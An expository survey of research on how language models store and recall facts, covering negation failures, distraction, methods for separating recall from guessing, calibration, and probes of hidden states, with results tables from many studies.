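Context should sometimes override a typical fact. Most apples are edible, but a rotten one isn't. Do and Pavlick (2021), in *Are Rotten Apples Edible?*, built a test called WINOVENTI around such exceptions, with 2,176 pairs of prompts like these:

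- Zeke says that the apple is delicious. The apple is [MASK].
- Zeke says that the apple is rotten. The apple is [MASK].

The model has to rank "edible" above "inedible" in the first prompt and below it in the second. Do and Pavlick used BERT's weakness with negation to find typical properties. They collected words that BERT-large ranked highly for both "The apple is" and "The apple is not", then asked people for a contrasting word and a pair of opening sentences that differ in one word. They kept only items for which BERT-large preferred the typical property when there was no opening sentence.

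| Accuracy, % | Typical case | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 81.3 | 29.2 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 77.7 | 32.4 |
| People | 91.1 | 90.2 |

BERT-large's 18.4% accuracy on exceptions is far below the 50% expected from guessing because of how the test items were selected. A model that ignored the opening sentence would score 100% on typical cases and 0% on exceptions. A better measure is how much the opening sentence changes the answer. BERT-large chose the typical word in 89.8% of typical cases and 81.6% of exceptions, a difference of 8 points, compared with 81 points for people.

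Do and Pavlick take the results as strong evidence that these models merely recall associations rather than truly encode common sense. The test shows that BERT-large rarely adjusts a typical property to the situation, but not that it lacks the general fact that apples are edible, which is all that "Most apples are [MASK]." tests. Some of the largest errors also had little to do with the object. In 13 of BERT-large's 20 worst failures, the wrong answer was "empty", a word it seems to rank highly in many contexts.

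Fine-tuning the models on exceptions alone improved their answers to new exceptions but worsened their answers to typical cases. Fine-tuning on a mixture of the two helped only slightly with exceptions.

Another of Ettinger's tests suggests that scoring only the top answer can miss some sensitivity to context. BERT-large completed both "which customer the waitress had" and "which waitress the customer had" with "served", although waitresses normally serve customers. But its probability for "served" was 0.6 lower in the second sentence.

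Ettinger also tested whether BERT could use one sentence to predict a missing word in the next. In one item, someone asks whether the black and white stripes on a zoo animal are painted, and the missing word is "zebra". BERT-large's first answer was "cat". Across 34 items, it ranked the expected word first 35.3% of the time. This fell to 17.4% when Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence, so BERT-large was using the order of the words as well as the words themselves.

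### What a gap after "not" asks for

"A robin is a ___" has a few good answers, but "A robin is not a ___" has thousands, including "tree", "spoon" and "lawyer". No single word should get a high probability, and the tester can't write a sensible answer key. Ettinger therefore compared the probabilities the model gave to two chosen words instead of checking its top answer.

Writers also use "not" mainly to deny something that a reader might expect. They have a reason to write that penguins cannot fly, but little reason to write that birds cannot read. A model trained to predict what people write may therefore give "fly" a high probability after "birds cannot", even if it would classify the whole sentence as false. *Context Matters* (Gubelmann and Handschuh, 2022) tested negation with more attention to how people use it in context and reached a much more optimistic conclusion about the models.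 But BERT-large, which looked fairly sensitive to negation on that test, failed later control tests.

A model in a cloze probe always has a top answer, even for a prompt like "Birds cannot ___", which a person could call too vague or leave blank. Kassner and Schütze call this a key problem with LAMA. They found no probability threshold that separated valid answers to plain prompts from invalid answers to negated ones. For example, BERT-large gave the wrong answer "fly" a probability of 0.74 after "Birds cannot", but gave the right answer "Toyota" only 0.25 after "Lexus is owned by", so any threshold that rejects "fly" also rejects "Toyota".

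It is also unclear how well people would do on some of these tests. Kassner and Schütze assume that a person would ignore "Talk?" and answer "fly", but they didn't test anyone. Ettinger chose the robin sentences because people's brains respond to them in a surprising way. The N400, a signal that electrodes on the scalp pick up about 400 milliseconds after someone reads a word, reflects how well the word fits the context. In a 1983 experiment by Fischler and colleagues, this signal indicated that people expected "bird" more than "tree" even after "A robin is not a". So BERT's failure resembles people's first reaction. But people can correct that reaction when they have time, and the people who took Do and Pavlick's test handled exceptions almost as well as typical cases.

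### Negation in current models

Negation is still a problem for models in 2026. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly released models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". As in Ettinger's test, the models chose between two words, one right for the plain sentence and the other for the negated one. They chose correctly in 92–97% of the plain sentences but only 45–58% of the negated ones, where guessing would score 50%.

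Zhou and colleagues also measured sensitivity. This is how often adding "not" shifts the two words' relative probabilities in the right direction. Suppose a model gives "bird" 0.40 and "dog" 0.01 for an animal that can fly, and "bird" 0.20 and "dog" 0.10 for one that cannot. The model still gets the negated sentence wrong, but "dog" has gone from one fortieth as probable as "bird" to half as probable. The models' probabilities shifted in the right direction in 95–98% of cases.

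To find out why the answers were still wrong, the researchers stopped the later layers of each network from using information from other words in the sentence. Accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best layer for each model, but the improvement suggests that later layers often override a correct response to "not" with a familiar association.

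In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including two commercial ones, with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They counted a question only if the model had correctly answered the version without "not".

| Model | Same answer after negation, % |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 37.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7 |
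| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 71.1 |

These figures can't be compared directly with BERT-large's 31.3% on ConceptNet, because that figure includes questions the model had got wrong. The questions here are also mostly about specific facts, pictures and logic puzzles. A listener might take "What is not the capital of Spain?" for a slip of the tongue, but a model that answers "Madrid" still hasn't answered the question as written.

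The models repeated an answer more often when their confidence in it was higher, so repetition is weak evidence that a model lacks the fact. When the answer changed, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city. The models also tended to switch to the same replacements, so a model that usually switches to "Paris" is likely to fail when the question is about France.

Yoon and colleagues traced part of the failure in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to weak suppression of the original answer. In one attention head, the share of attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model handled negation correctly, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. Further training, which required a stronger correction when the model was more confident, raised the share of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.6% on questions like those used in training, and from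 46.9% to 85.0% on other kinds. Accuracy on the plain questions barely changed, since the model already had the facts and only needed to learn how to handle "not".

The wording of the negation matters too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about whether a conclusion followed from a statement, mostly without letting them reason step by step first. Claude Opus 4.7 got 78.1% right when the question began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but 20.8% when it began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%.

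Hasan and colleagues point out that the second wording is ambiguous, which may explain this apparently severe failure of logic. "Is it not correct that birds can fly?" often invites the listener to agree, and most people would answer "yes", but the answer key requires "no". These models may have understood the question in its everyday sense, so their low scores are weak evidence about whether they can reason with "not".

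### Distraction in current models

Misleading words still affect newer models, though they don't always change the answer. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They found that any word in the earlier text becomes more probable as an answer, even a random word such as "Promotion". Distracting words that were initially very improbable often became 10 to 100 times as probable. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. For example, when the question was about mangoes, a statement that bananas are green inside was more distracting than a statement that they are white inside.

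After a distracting sentence, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) still ranked the right answer first on questions about capitals, although the distracting word rose from an average rank of about 1,757 to about 38. Questions about fruit colours were much more vulnerable to distraction. The average lead of the right colour over the wrong one corresponded to a probability ratio of about 2.6 for the inside of a fruit and 8.5 for the outside, compared with more than 2,000 for capitals. A tester who puts worked examples before a colour question may therefore make the colours in those examples more probable as well as explaining the task.

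Niu and colleagues then searched for the attention heads responsible. Switching off 36 of the model's 1,024 heads pushed the distracting word for capitals back to an average rank of about 1,290, with little effect on the model's other abilities. For the inside colour of fruit, switching off a different 56 heads raised the right answer's lead from a factor of 2.6 to about 70,000. A large increase is unsurprising because the search chose heads that would widen this lead, but the researchers measured it on questions not used in the search. Switching off heads can't add facts to a model, so the information that favours "orange" for the inside of a mango must already have been in the model or the prompt, even where a distracting word had nearly overtaken it.

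## Telling recall from guessing

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored her birthplace, or it may have guessed from her Swedish-sounding name. The answer is the same either way, so researchers also examine how the model answers for people who don't exist, what happens inside the network, and what the training text contained.

### Names that give the answer away

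Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze argued in 2020 that part of BERT's score on LAMA came from names that make the answer easy to guess, and they used filters to remove such items. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these filters to autoregressive models. The first flags an item if the answer appears in the subject's name. The second gives the model a prompt such as "[X] is a common name in the following country:" and flags the item if its answer is among the ten most probable next tokens.

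Filtering removes some recalled facts along with the guesses, so the fall in a model's score doesn't measure how often it guessed. The second filter, for example, would probably flag Astrid Lindgren even if the model had stored her birthplace.

### Four ways to complete a sentence

Saynova and colleagues also developed PRISM, a method for collecting examples of four situations in which a model predicts a word. They ask three questions about each prediction:

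1. Does it complete a fact? A prompt about a birthplace needs a place name, so "the" doesn't count.
2. Is the model confident? The answer has to be among its top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the prompt.
3. Could the model have used a shortcut? Besides applying the two name filters, the researchers replace the subject with a word such as "He" or "It" to see whether the template alone suggests the answer. They also use Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the subject is well known enough for the model to have memorised the fact.

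The examples in the table come from GPT-2 XL.

| Situation | Prompt | Prediction | How the researchers chose such examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Benjamin later joined a number of | other | The original sentence doesn't continue with a name or number |
| Guesswork | Joseph Clay was originally from | Ohio | Little-known subject, and the answer appears for only one paraphrase |
| Heuristics | Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of | Japan | Invented subject, confident answer, one detected shortcut |
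| Exact recall | Thomas Ong is a citizen of | Singapore | Better-known subject, confident and correct answer, no detected shortcut |

PRISM leaves out unclear cases. Its exact-recall set covers only 191 different facts for GPT-2 XL and 601 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The invented subjects are the most convincing part of the design. The researchers checked that the names matched nothing in Wikidata, so a confident answer about Hirashima Hideyoshi can't come from a memorised fact about him. Yet the filters found no shortcut behind 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's confident answers about invented subjects. For example, the model linked "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. More than half of the 1,771 answers were about invented capital cities, which the name filter doesn't cover. A prediction about a real subject can therefore pass every filter and still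 be a guess.

Saynova and colleagues then checked 1,209 facts from CounterFact, a dataset that earlier researchers had used to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The model had answered all of them correctly, and those researchers treated the answers as recall. But 510 of the answers probably rested on heuristics. The template suggested the answer in 335 cases, the person's name in 155, and both in 20. For example, GPT-2 XL completed "MacApp, a product created by" with "Apple". Separately, 365 of the facts concerned subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them.

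The two groups share 172 facts, so 703 of the 1,209 had at least one warning sign, and 478 were known to pass both checks. These figures don't give the exact number of guesses, because the model may have recalled some facts despite an available shortcut, and page views only roughly indicate what was in its training data. CounterFact also has just one prompt per fact, so the researchers couldn't test whether the 478 answers would stay the same if the prompts were reworded.

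### What happens inside the network

If recall and guessing use different parts of a network, researchers might be able to tell them apart by looking at its internal activity. In causal tracing, researchers add noise to the representation of the prompt's subject, which usually makes the model's original answer less probable. They then restore the network's original state at one word position and layer at a time, and measure how much of the lost probability is recovered.

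Saynova and colleagues recovered most of the probability for the exact-recall examples by restoring the middle layers at the subject's last token. The feed-forward sublayers, which process each position separately, were the important components there. Earlier researchers had interpreted this pattern as the network retrieving stored facts. The generic-text and guesswork examples depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt, and no single position was decisive for the heuristic examples.

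In a second experiment on GPT-2 XL, the researchers stopped the last position in the prompt from receiving information from the subject. The answer's probability fell by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. For heuristics, the probability fell slightly when the cue was a person's name but rose when the cue was the template.

Averaging causal tracing results across examples can hide these differences. Even when the model relied on guesses or heuristics in two-thirds of the examples, the average still looked roughly like exact recall. A researcher who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that the model recalled a fact in every example.

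But the example sets differ in more than recall. The exact-recall examples involve better-known subjects and correct answers, while the heuristic examples involve subjects that don't exist, so the middle layers could be responding partly to a familiar name. The patterns also changed when the researchers used predictions with low probabilities, so confidence may explain some of the difference.

Even so, the internal patterns contain useful information about individual predictions. A small classifier trained on the causal-tracing results correctly sorted new GPT-2 XL examples into the four situations 73% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It recognised 180 of the 250 exact-recall examples and mistook 52 for heuristics. The 73% measures agreement with PRISM's labels, so any mistakes in those labels affect it too.

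### Counting words in the training text

Another way to explain a model's answer is to examine its training text. In their work on data statistics, Elazar and colleagues tested three possible influences: whether the exact sentence was in that text, how often the answer appeared with the template, and how often it appeared with the subject.

Researchers found that "Safari" occurs in the same sentence as "Apple" 269 times in their copy of BERT's training text, and with "Google" 256 times. "Apple" is also the right answer to "Safari is a product of", so a correct answer to that prompt alone doesn't show whether a model used the relation or how often the words occur together. The researchers therefore added prompts such as "Safari was sold to", which call for the same type of answer but express a different relation. A model that answers "Apple" to both is probably ignoring the relation.

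To estimate the effect of a cue X on an answer Y, they adjusted for other variables Z:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

The "do" means changing X and leaving everything else alone. For subjects and answers, X is whether an answer is the one that occurs most often with the subject, and Z is how often the two occur together, grouped into five broad bands. The table shows how many percentage points each cue adds to the chance that the model gives the answer the cue favours.

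| Model | Exact sentence | Template and answer | Subject and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained on BERT's text | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

A model that always followed a cue would score 100 in that cue's column. The effect in the last column comes from training, because networks with random parameters stayed within half a point of zero there. RoBERTa-base learned from the same text as BERT-base but relied on different cues, so the counts alone don't determine which cues a model relies on.

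The averages also combine relations with very different effects. For the 25 retrained versions of BERT-base, the subject–answer effect was 57.7 points for manufacturers and 57.6 for capitals, but only 1.9 for birthplaces. The figure for capitals may partly reflect BERT's trouble with negation, because the added prompts include "[X] is not the capital of [Y]".

The method relies on the researchers having measured everything that affects both the counts and the answers, which they can't verify. Co-occurrence also isn't necessarily a shortcut, because a model can learn a fact from the same sentence that raises the count. A sentence stating that Paris is the capital of France, for example, adds one to the count for "Paris" and "France".

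### Tracing facts to their passages

Counting sentences that contain two names misses many relevant passages, because a Wikipedia article may call the Buffalo Bills "the team". It can also include irrelevant ones, because "Buffalo" may mean the city. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled what such mentions refer to throughout English Wikipedia, using its links, a program that identifies names and another that works out what words such as "he" and "the team" refer to. They then trained 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters on this text alone and recorded when each model saw each passage during training.

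The best predictor of the largest LMEnt model's accuracy was the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer. This count predicted accuracy better than Wikipedia page views, which PRISM uses to decide whether a model is likely to have memorised a fact. LMEnt models answered 66% of questions correctly when the subject and answer often occurred together, but only 7.4% of all questions in the test, most of which are about obscure facts.

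This correlation is consistent with both recall and association. A passage that mentions a person and a city may state that the person was born there, or only that the person gave a concert there. LMEnt lets a tester look up the passages and check. A tester could also collect questions whose subject and answer never occur in the same passage. The share the model answers correctly would estimate how often it guesses well or combines information from separate passages.

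A model can answer a question correctly at one point in training and wrongly later. Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model every 20,000 steps and counted a fact as learned if the model got at least one question about it right. It learned 8% of the facts that appeared in one to ten passages between two tests, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than a thousand. Since one right answer was enough, some of the forgotten facts may have been only lucky guesses.

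Researchers also tried to overwrite a model's answers with prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The model was most likely to repeat the false answer when the subject and the original answer had rarely occurred together in training. Answers that had switched between right and wrong during training were also easier to overwrite. Resistance to a false statement may therefore indicate how strongly a model associates two things, but it doesn't show that the model has learned the right relation between them.

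### Removing facts from the training text

A more direct test is to remove a fact from the training text and see whether the model still gives the right answer. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* while teaching Persian to a small, 572-million-parameter English model. They selected 500 facts, removed different amounts of text about them from the Persian training data, and trained a separate model on each version.

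Each question had five possible answers, so random guessing would score 20%. In the hard version, the wrong answers were similar to the right one, such as other major Iranian cities for the birthplace of an Iranian. In the easier version, the researchers drew the wrong answers at random from the same relation.

| Persian training text | Text removed, % | Accuracy, hard options | Accuracy, random options |
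|---|---|---|---|
| No Persian training | – | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Full text | 0 | 46.6 | 61.6 |
| Without sentences containing both subject and answer | 0.61 | 40.0 | 54.2 |
| Without any sentence containing the subject | 8.50 | 32.4 | 42.4 |
| Without a similar amount of other text | 7.79 | 47.2 | 61.4 |

Removing sentences that mention both the subject and the answer from the training text lowered accuracy on the hard questions by only 6.6 points, while removing every sentence about the subject lowered it by 14.2 points. The model had probably learned some of the facts from neighbouring sentences, so a researcher who removes only the sentences containing both words may wrongly conclude that the remaining right answers are guesses. Removing unrelated text made almost no difference, so the drops were not mainly due to the model having less text to train on.

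Lost facts explain only part of the last drop. A model trained without a person's name in Persian also has less chance to connect it with the English name. Oji and colleagues tried to separate these effects by replacing the removed sentences with neutral ones that mention the subject. Accuracy on the hard questions fell further, to 28.0%, but when they phrased the test as questions and answers, the model trained on neutral sentences did slightly better than the one trained without any mentions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar names.

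The facts also remained in the English training text. With all Persian mentions removed, the model was right in Persian on 39.9% of the hard questions it had answered correctly in English, and on 24.4% of those it hadn't. Some knowledge seems to have carried over from English, although most did not.

Comparing results from the two sets of wrong answers shows the influence of name cues. Of the facts the model got right in English, it got 55.2% of those about Persian-related subjects right with random options, and 48.7% of those about other subjects. With hard options, the figures were 25.0% and 41.5%. A Persian name helps the model pick out an Iranian city from a random list, but not when all the options are Iranian cities. The 25.0% is based on only about 24 facts, so it is a rough estimate.

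### Training without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other named things throughout the training text with labels such as "PERSON184", keeping each label consistent within a document. They compared models trained on this text with otherwise identical models trained on the original.

For a model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy without a supporting passage fell from 40.3% to 3.8% on LAMA and from 39.7% to 1.9% on SQuAD. Removing the mentions brought the scores close to zero even though the name-finding program had missed an estimated 10–13% of them.

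The 3.8% doesn't prove that the other 36.5 points were recall, because removing names takes away cues as well as facts. A model that never sees Italian names can't learn that people with those names often come from Italy. The researchers also replace names in the test questions, so no model could work out the birthplace of "PERSON184" without a passage about that person, however many facts it had stored.

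One table lists a closed-book score for real names. A model with 1.7 billion parameters averages 2.9% across LAMA and SQuAD, the same as with replaced names. The paper doesn't discuss this result, and because the two scores are identical, it is unclear whether the researchers ran a separate test.

The 40.3% is also hard to interpret because Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned their models on training questions from each benchmark. This gives an ordinary model a chance to learn the common answers, as the trained prompts for BERT did. Replacing names with arbitrary labels removes that advantage too. The comparison shows that success on LAMA depends on names, but not how much of the score comes from stored facts, name cues or common answers.

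### Whether confidence tracks accuracy

A model might assign lower probabilities to its guesses than to facts it recalls. Kissling and colleagues tested this on BEAR with 21 autoregressive and 8 masked models. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

BEAR gives each candidate sentence a log-likelihood ℓ. Kissling and colleagues turned these scores into probabilities and took the highest as the model's confidence:

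confidence = max_i [exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)]

The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points. The average is over 20 groups of equal size, formed by sorting the model's answers by confidence. The last column uses five templates for each fact instead of one.

| Model | Accuracy, % | Error, one template | Error, averaged over five |
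|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (7 billion parameters) | 62.4 | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 62.2 | 8.6 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 53.9 | 19.3 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 51.0 | 11.4 | 3.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 21.1 | 44.1 | 14.4 |
| BERT-large | 19.3 | 45.2 | 19.8 |

With one template, most models were overconfident, and the masked models were by far the worst. Averaging over templates helped because it lowers confidence when the answers disagree. Suppose a model chooses "Afghanistan" in three of five templates, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Its averaged confidence is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 5, or 0.48, since the two templates that gave other answers count as zero. Counting only how many templates agreed worked much less well.

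The masked models' scores aren't true sentence probabilities, so turning them into percentages can produce misleading confidence. Kissling and colleagues consider this the main reason for the gap between the two kinds of model. The masked models' errors don't necessarily mean they are worse at distinguishing what they have stored from what they haven't.

Calibration error also depends on the number of possible answers. For autoregressive models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, more options generally reduced the error. For larger autoregressive models and masked models, the error sometimes rose at first and stabilized only at about 15 to 20 options. Calibration figures from a test with four options are therefore hard to compare with those from a test with sixty.

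Adding "possibly" to a template often improved calibration, as the researchers had expected. But adding "certainly" also reduced overconfidence in two instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, so the models' probabilities didn't consistently reflect the meaning of the words.

More accurate models tended to have lower calibration errors. Kissling and colleagues think this is mainly because the models got more answers right, not because they got better at recognising errors. An overconfident model can narrow the gap between its confidence and its accuracy by answering more questions correctly while its confidence stays the same.

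Good calibration doesn't show that a model is recalling facts rather than guessing. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to "South Korea" for everyone with a Korean name, and 80% of them are South Korean citizens. The model is perfectly calibrated on these questions, even if it hasn't stored any individual's citizenship. Consistent answers across paraphrases don't show recall either, since answers about PRISM's invented people were also consistent.

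### What a commonsense test would need

Most of this evidence concerns named people, places and organisations. Cohen and colleagues left ordinary nouns in their training text, and the 3-billion-parameter model trained without names scored 45.5% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 40.8% for the counterpart trained with them. Removing names therefore doesn't test whether a model has stored commonsense facts such as the colour of bananas.

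A commonsense test would first need its own filters for questions that a model can answer by guessing. The word "blackbird" contains the bird's colour, much as "Apple Watch" contains the name of its maker. A template may favour "green" for every object, and a model may guess "yellow" for an unfamiliar fruit because many fruits are yellow. Invented nouns could help detect such guesses. If a model confidently completes "Most blickets are" with "green", the answer must come from the template or the sound of the word. The prompt could then describe a blicket as a fruit, to measure how much the category alone affects the answer.

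The relevant training text would be harder to find for commonsense facts than for facts about named people. An index of the model's training text would have to separate "orange" the fruit from "orange" the colour, and include the statements of colour that word counts from books miss. Some evidence for a commonsense fact is also spread over many sentences that never state it, so no single passage can be identified as its source.

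Norlund and colleagues provide the closest existing example of removal: they deleted captions that mention both a test object and a colour. The Persian results suggest why more thorough deletion would be useful, because information can remain in nearby sentences. But deleting every sentence about bananas would also remove what the model needs to learn what a banana is.

A stronger design would train matched models on text that is identical except for one fact. Bananas could be yellow throughout one version and blue throughout the other, including in sentences that give the colour indirectly. If the models' answers changed to match, the answers would have to come from what the text said about bananas, because the template and the list of colours would be the same. A third version could remove the colour statements but keep other text about bananas, and a fourth could remove an equal amount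 of unrelated text. The wrong options should include the colours of similar fruits, just as the hard Persian questions use cities from the same region.

Testing calibration on commonsense questions would also need a different answer key. Each BEAR question has one right answer, so a probability of 0.5 indicates uncertainty about that answer. But a probability of 0.5 for "red" after "Most apples are" may reflect that apples come in several colours. A commonsense test would have to compare the model's probabilities with how common each colour is, and measure its uncertainty about those proportions separately.

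## Knowledge that token predictions miss

BERT-base ranks the right answer to "Rocky Balboa was born in [MASK]", "Philadelphia", only 26th. But *BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2021) found that "Philadelphia" came first when the prediction was read from the tenth of the model's twelve layers. A cloze probe tests only the final output, so a fact can appear to be missing when the network still holds information about it.

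BERT's output matrix is trained on the states of the last layer. Wallat and colleagues therefore trained a separate decoder for each layer to predict masked words in Wikipedia text, leaving BERT unchanged, and tested all twelve layers on the LAMA questions. Of the facts that at least one layer got right, the last layer missed 18% on T-REx and about a third on the other sources, including ConceptNet's commonsense statements.

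Twelve layers also give a model twelve chances to be right, so luck inflates these figures, as it does when a score uses the best of ten templates. Luck has less effect on average accuracy. Only 7% of T-REx's 41 relations had significantly higher average accuracy at an earlier layer than at the last one. After further training on SQuAD, where the model picks answers out of a passage, 43% did. The retrained model performed similarly to the original up to about the sixth layer and then fell behind. Training for a new task can therefore lower a cloze score even though the earlier layers still yield many of the answers.

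### Training a representation probe

Wallat and colleagues' decoders predict words. A representation probe is usually a simpler classifier, like the one that Paik and colleagues trained on CLIP's activations, and predicts a label such as whether an answer is correct. The tester collects questions with right and wrong answers, runs each pair through the model, and records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers *h*. The classifier then estimates

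p(correct | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to make the known labels as probable as possible. The language model's own parameters stay fixed.

If the probe works on new pairs, *h* contains information that separates right answers from wrong ones, but that information may not be the fact itself. The probe may have learned facts from its training labels, or it may rely on a property that often accompanies correct answers, such as how famous the subject is.

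In *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) predicted which true statements Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) would judge correctly, using only text representations from other models. On facts from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, the best outside model ranked a fact Llama got right above one it got wrong 81% of the time, compared with 61% for a classifier trained on Llama's own hidden states and 50% for guessing. The test set had fewer than 100 facts, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a classifier can evidently predict a model's successes without access to what the model has stored.

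The most basic way to check what a probe has learned is to test it on facts that were not in its training data. This rules out memorising, but the probe can still learn general patterns, such as which answers are common.

Another check is to train the same probe on a network with random parameters, as Zhong and colleagues did for their trained prompts. A tester can also keep the real network and shuffle the labels. If the probe does nearly as well with shuffled labels, its success comes from the set-up rather than from knowledge in the network.

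Description length measures how much the probe has to learn from its labels. Imagine sending someone 1,000 right-or-wrong labels when they already have the hidden states. Without a probe, each label costs one bit. With a probe trained on the labels sent so far, the cost is

total bits = Σ_i −log₂ p_i(label i)

where p_i is the probability the probe gives to the next label. Suppose one probe needs 100 labels before it gives every later label a probability of 0.9. The total is 100 + 900 × 0.15, or about 237 bits. If another probe needs 800 labels to get that far, its total is about 830 bits. Both end up equally accurate, but the second had to learn most of the task from the labels, which suggests that the information was hard to find in the hidden states or was not there.

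### Ranking answers to the same question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a study to find out whether models hold more facts than their token probabilities reveal. They score knowledge of a question by pairing every correct answer with every plausible wrong one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

A random scorer would have an average K of 0.5. K equals 1 only when every correct answer outranks every wrong one, which Gekhman and colleagues call perfect knowledge. The same model's K can differ depending on whether the scores come from its token probabilities or its hidden states.

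One of their examples is the question of which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table gives the scores from Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) for two correct answers and four wrong ones. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one makes eight pairs.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Representation probe |
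|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

When the answers are ranked by probability of generation, "Volvo" beats three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so K is 3/8. When Gemma judges each proposed answer, "Volvo Buses" beats three wrong answers and "Volvo" beats two, so K is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count as a win. The probe gets all eight pairs right, although it gives both correct answers a probability below 0.5 and would reject every answer with a cutoff of 0.5. This doesn't lower its score because K measures only the order of the answers.

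Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 test questions on four relations from Wikidata: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and fairly unambiguous. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma 2. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer, sampled 1,000 more, and added the correct answer by hand if it was missing, as it was for 64% of questions. Another language model labelled the answers, and a manual check of 1,080 labels put its estimated accuracy above 99%.

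The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. Each question was paired with the model's correct answer and a wrong answer that was also sampled from the model. Otherwise, if the right answers had come from easy questions and the wrong ones from hard questions, the probe could have succeeded by recognising easy questions. The researchers also removed overlaps between training and test facts. For marriages, this meant in part that no person asked about in training was an answer in the test, because knowing one spouse reveals the other.

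For all three models and all four relations, K was higher for the probe than for any of the scores from token probabilities. The average relative gap was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For example, if token probabilities put half of the pairs in the right order, a 40% gap would mean that the probe got 70% right.

### Answers that never appear

In 56% of the questions, all of the model's sampled answers were wrong. Yet in 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Excluding questions where the model had sampled a correct answer worded differently lowered this figure to 7.2%.

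If an answer never appears in 1,000 samples, an ordinary user would almost never see it. It may still be possible, since an answer with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of never appearing in that many samples (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Luck could explain some of the 9%. If a model produces only four different wrong answers, as Gemma did for the Volvo question, a random scorer would put a newly added right answer first one time in five. For marriages, though, the published counts suggest roughly 200 different answers per question, so a random scorer would rarely put the right answer first on a typical question.

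A harder objection is that only the right answer was added by hand. It is a real name connected with the subject, while the other candidates are the model's own guesses. The probe might rank a Finnish author first for a Finnish title because the name fits, even if the model has not stored who wrote the book. Researchers could test this by adding the correct answers to other questions about the same relation, such as other Finnish authors, to the candidates and checking whether the probe still ranks the right one first.

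Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the correct answer was added where it was missing, but in practice this would require already knowing the answer.

### What later studies found

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, compared the right answer with answers to other questions, much as the last objection requires. They tested eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions each and looked at the questions where the model did not rank the right answer's first token highest. For each of these, they checked whether that token outscored, in the middle layers, up to eight tokens from answers to other questions about the same relation.

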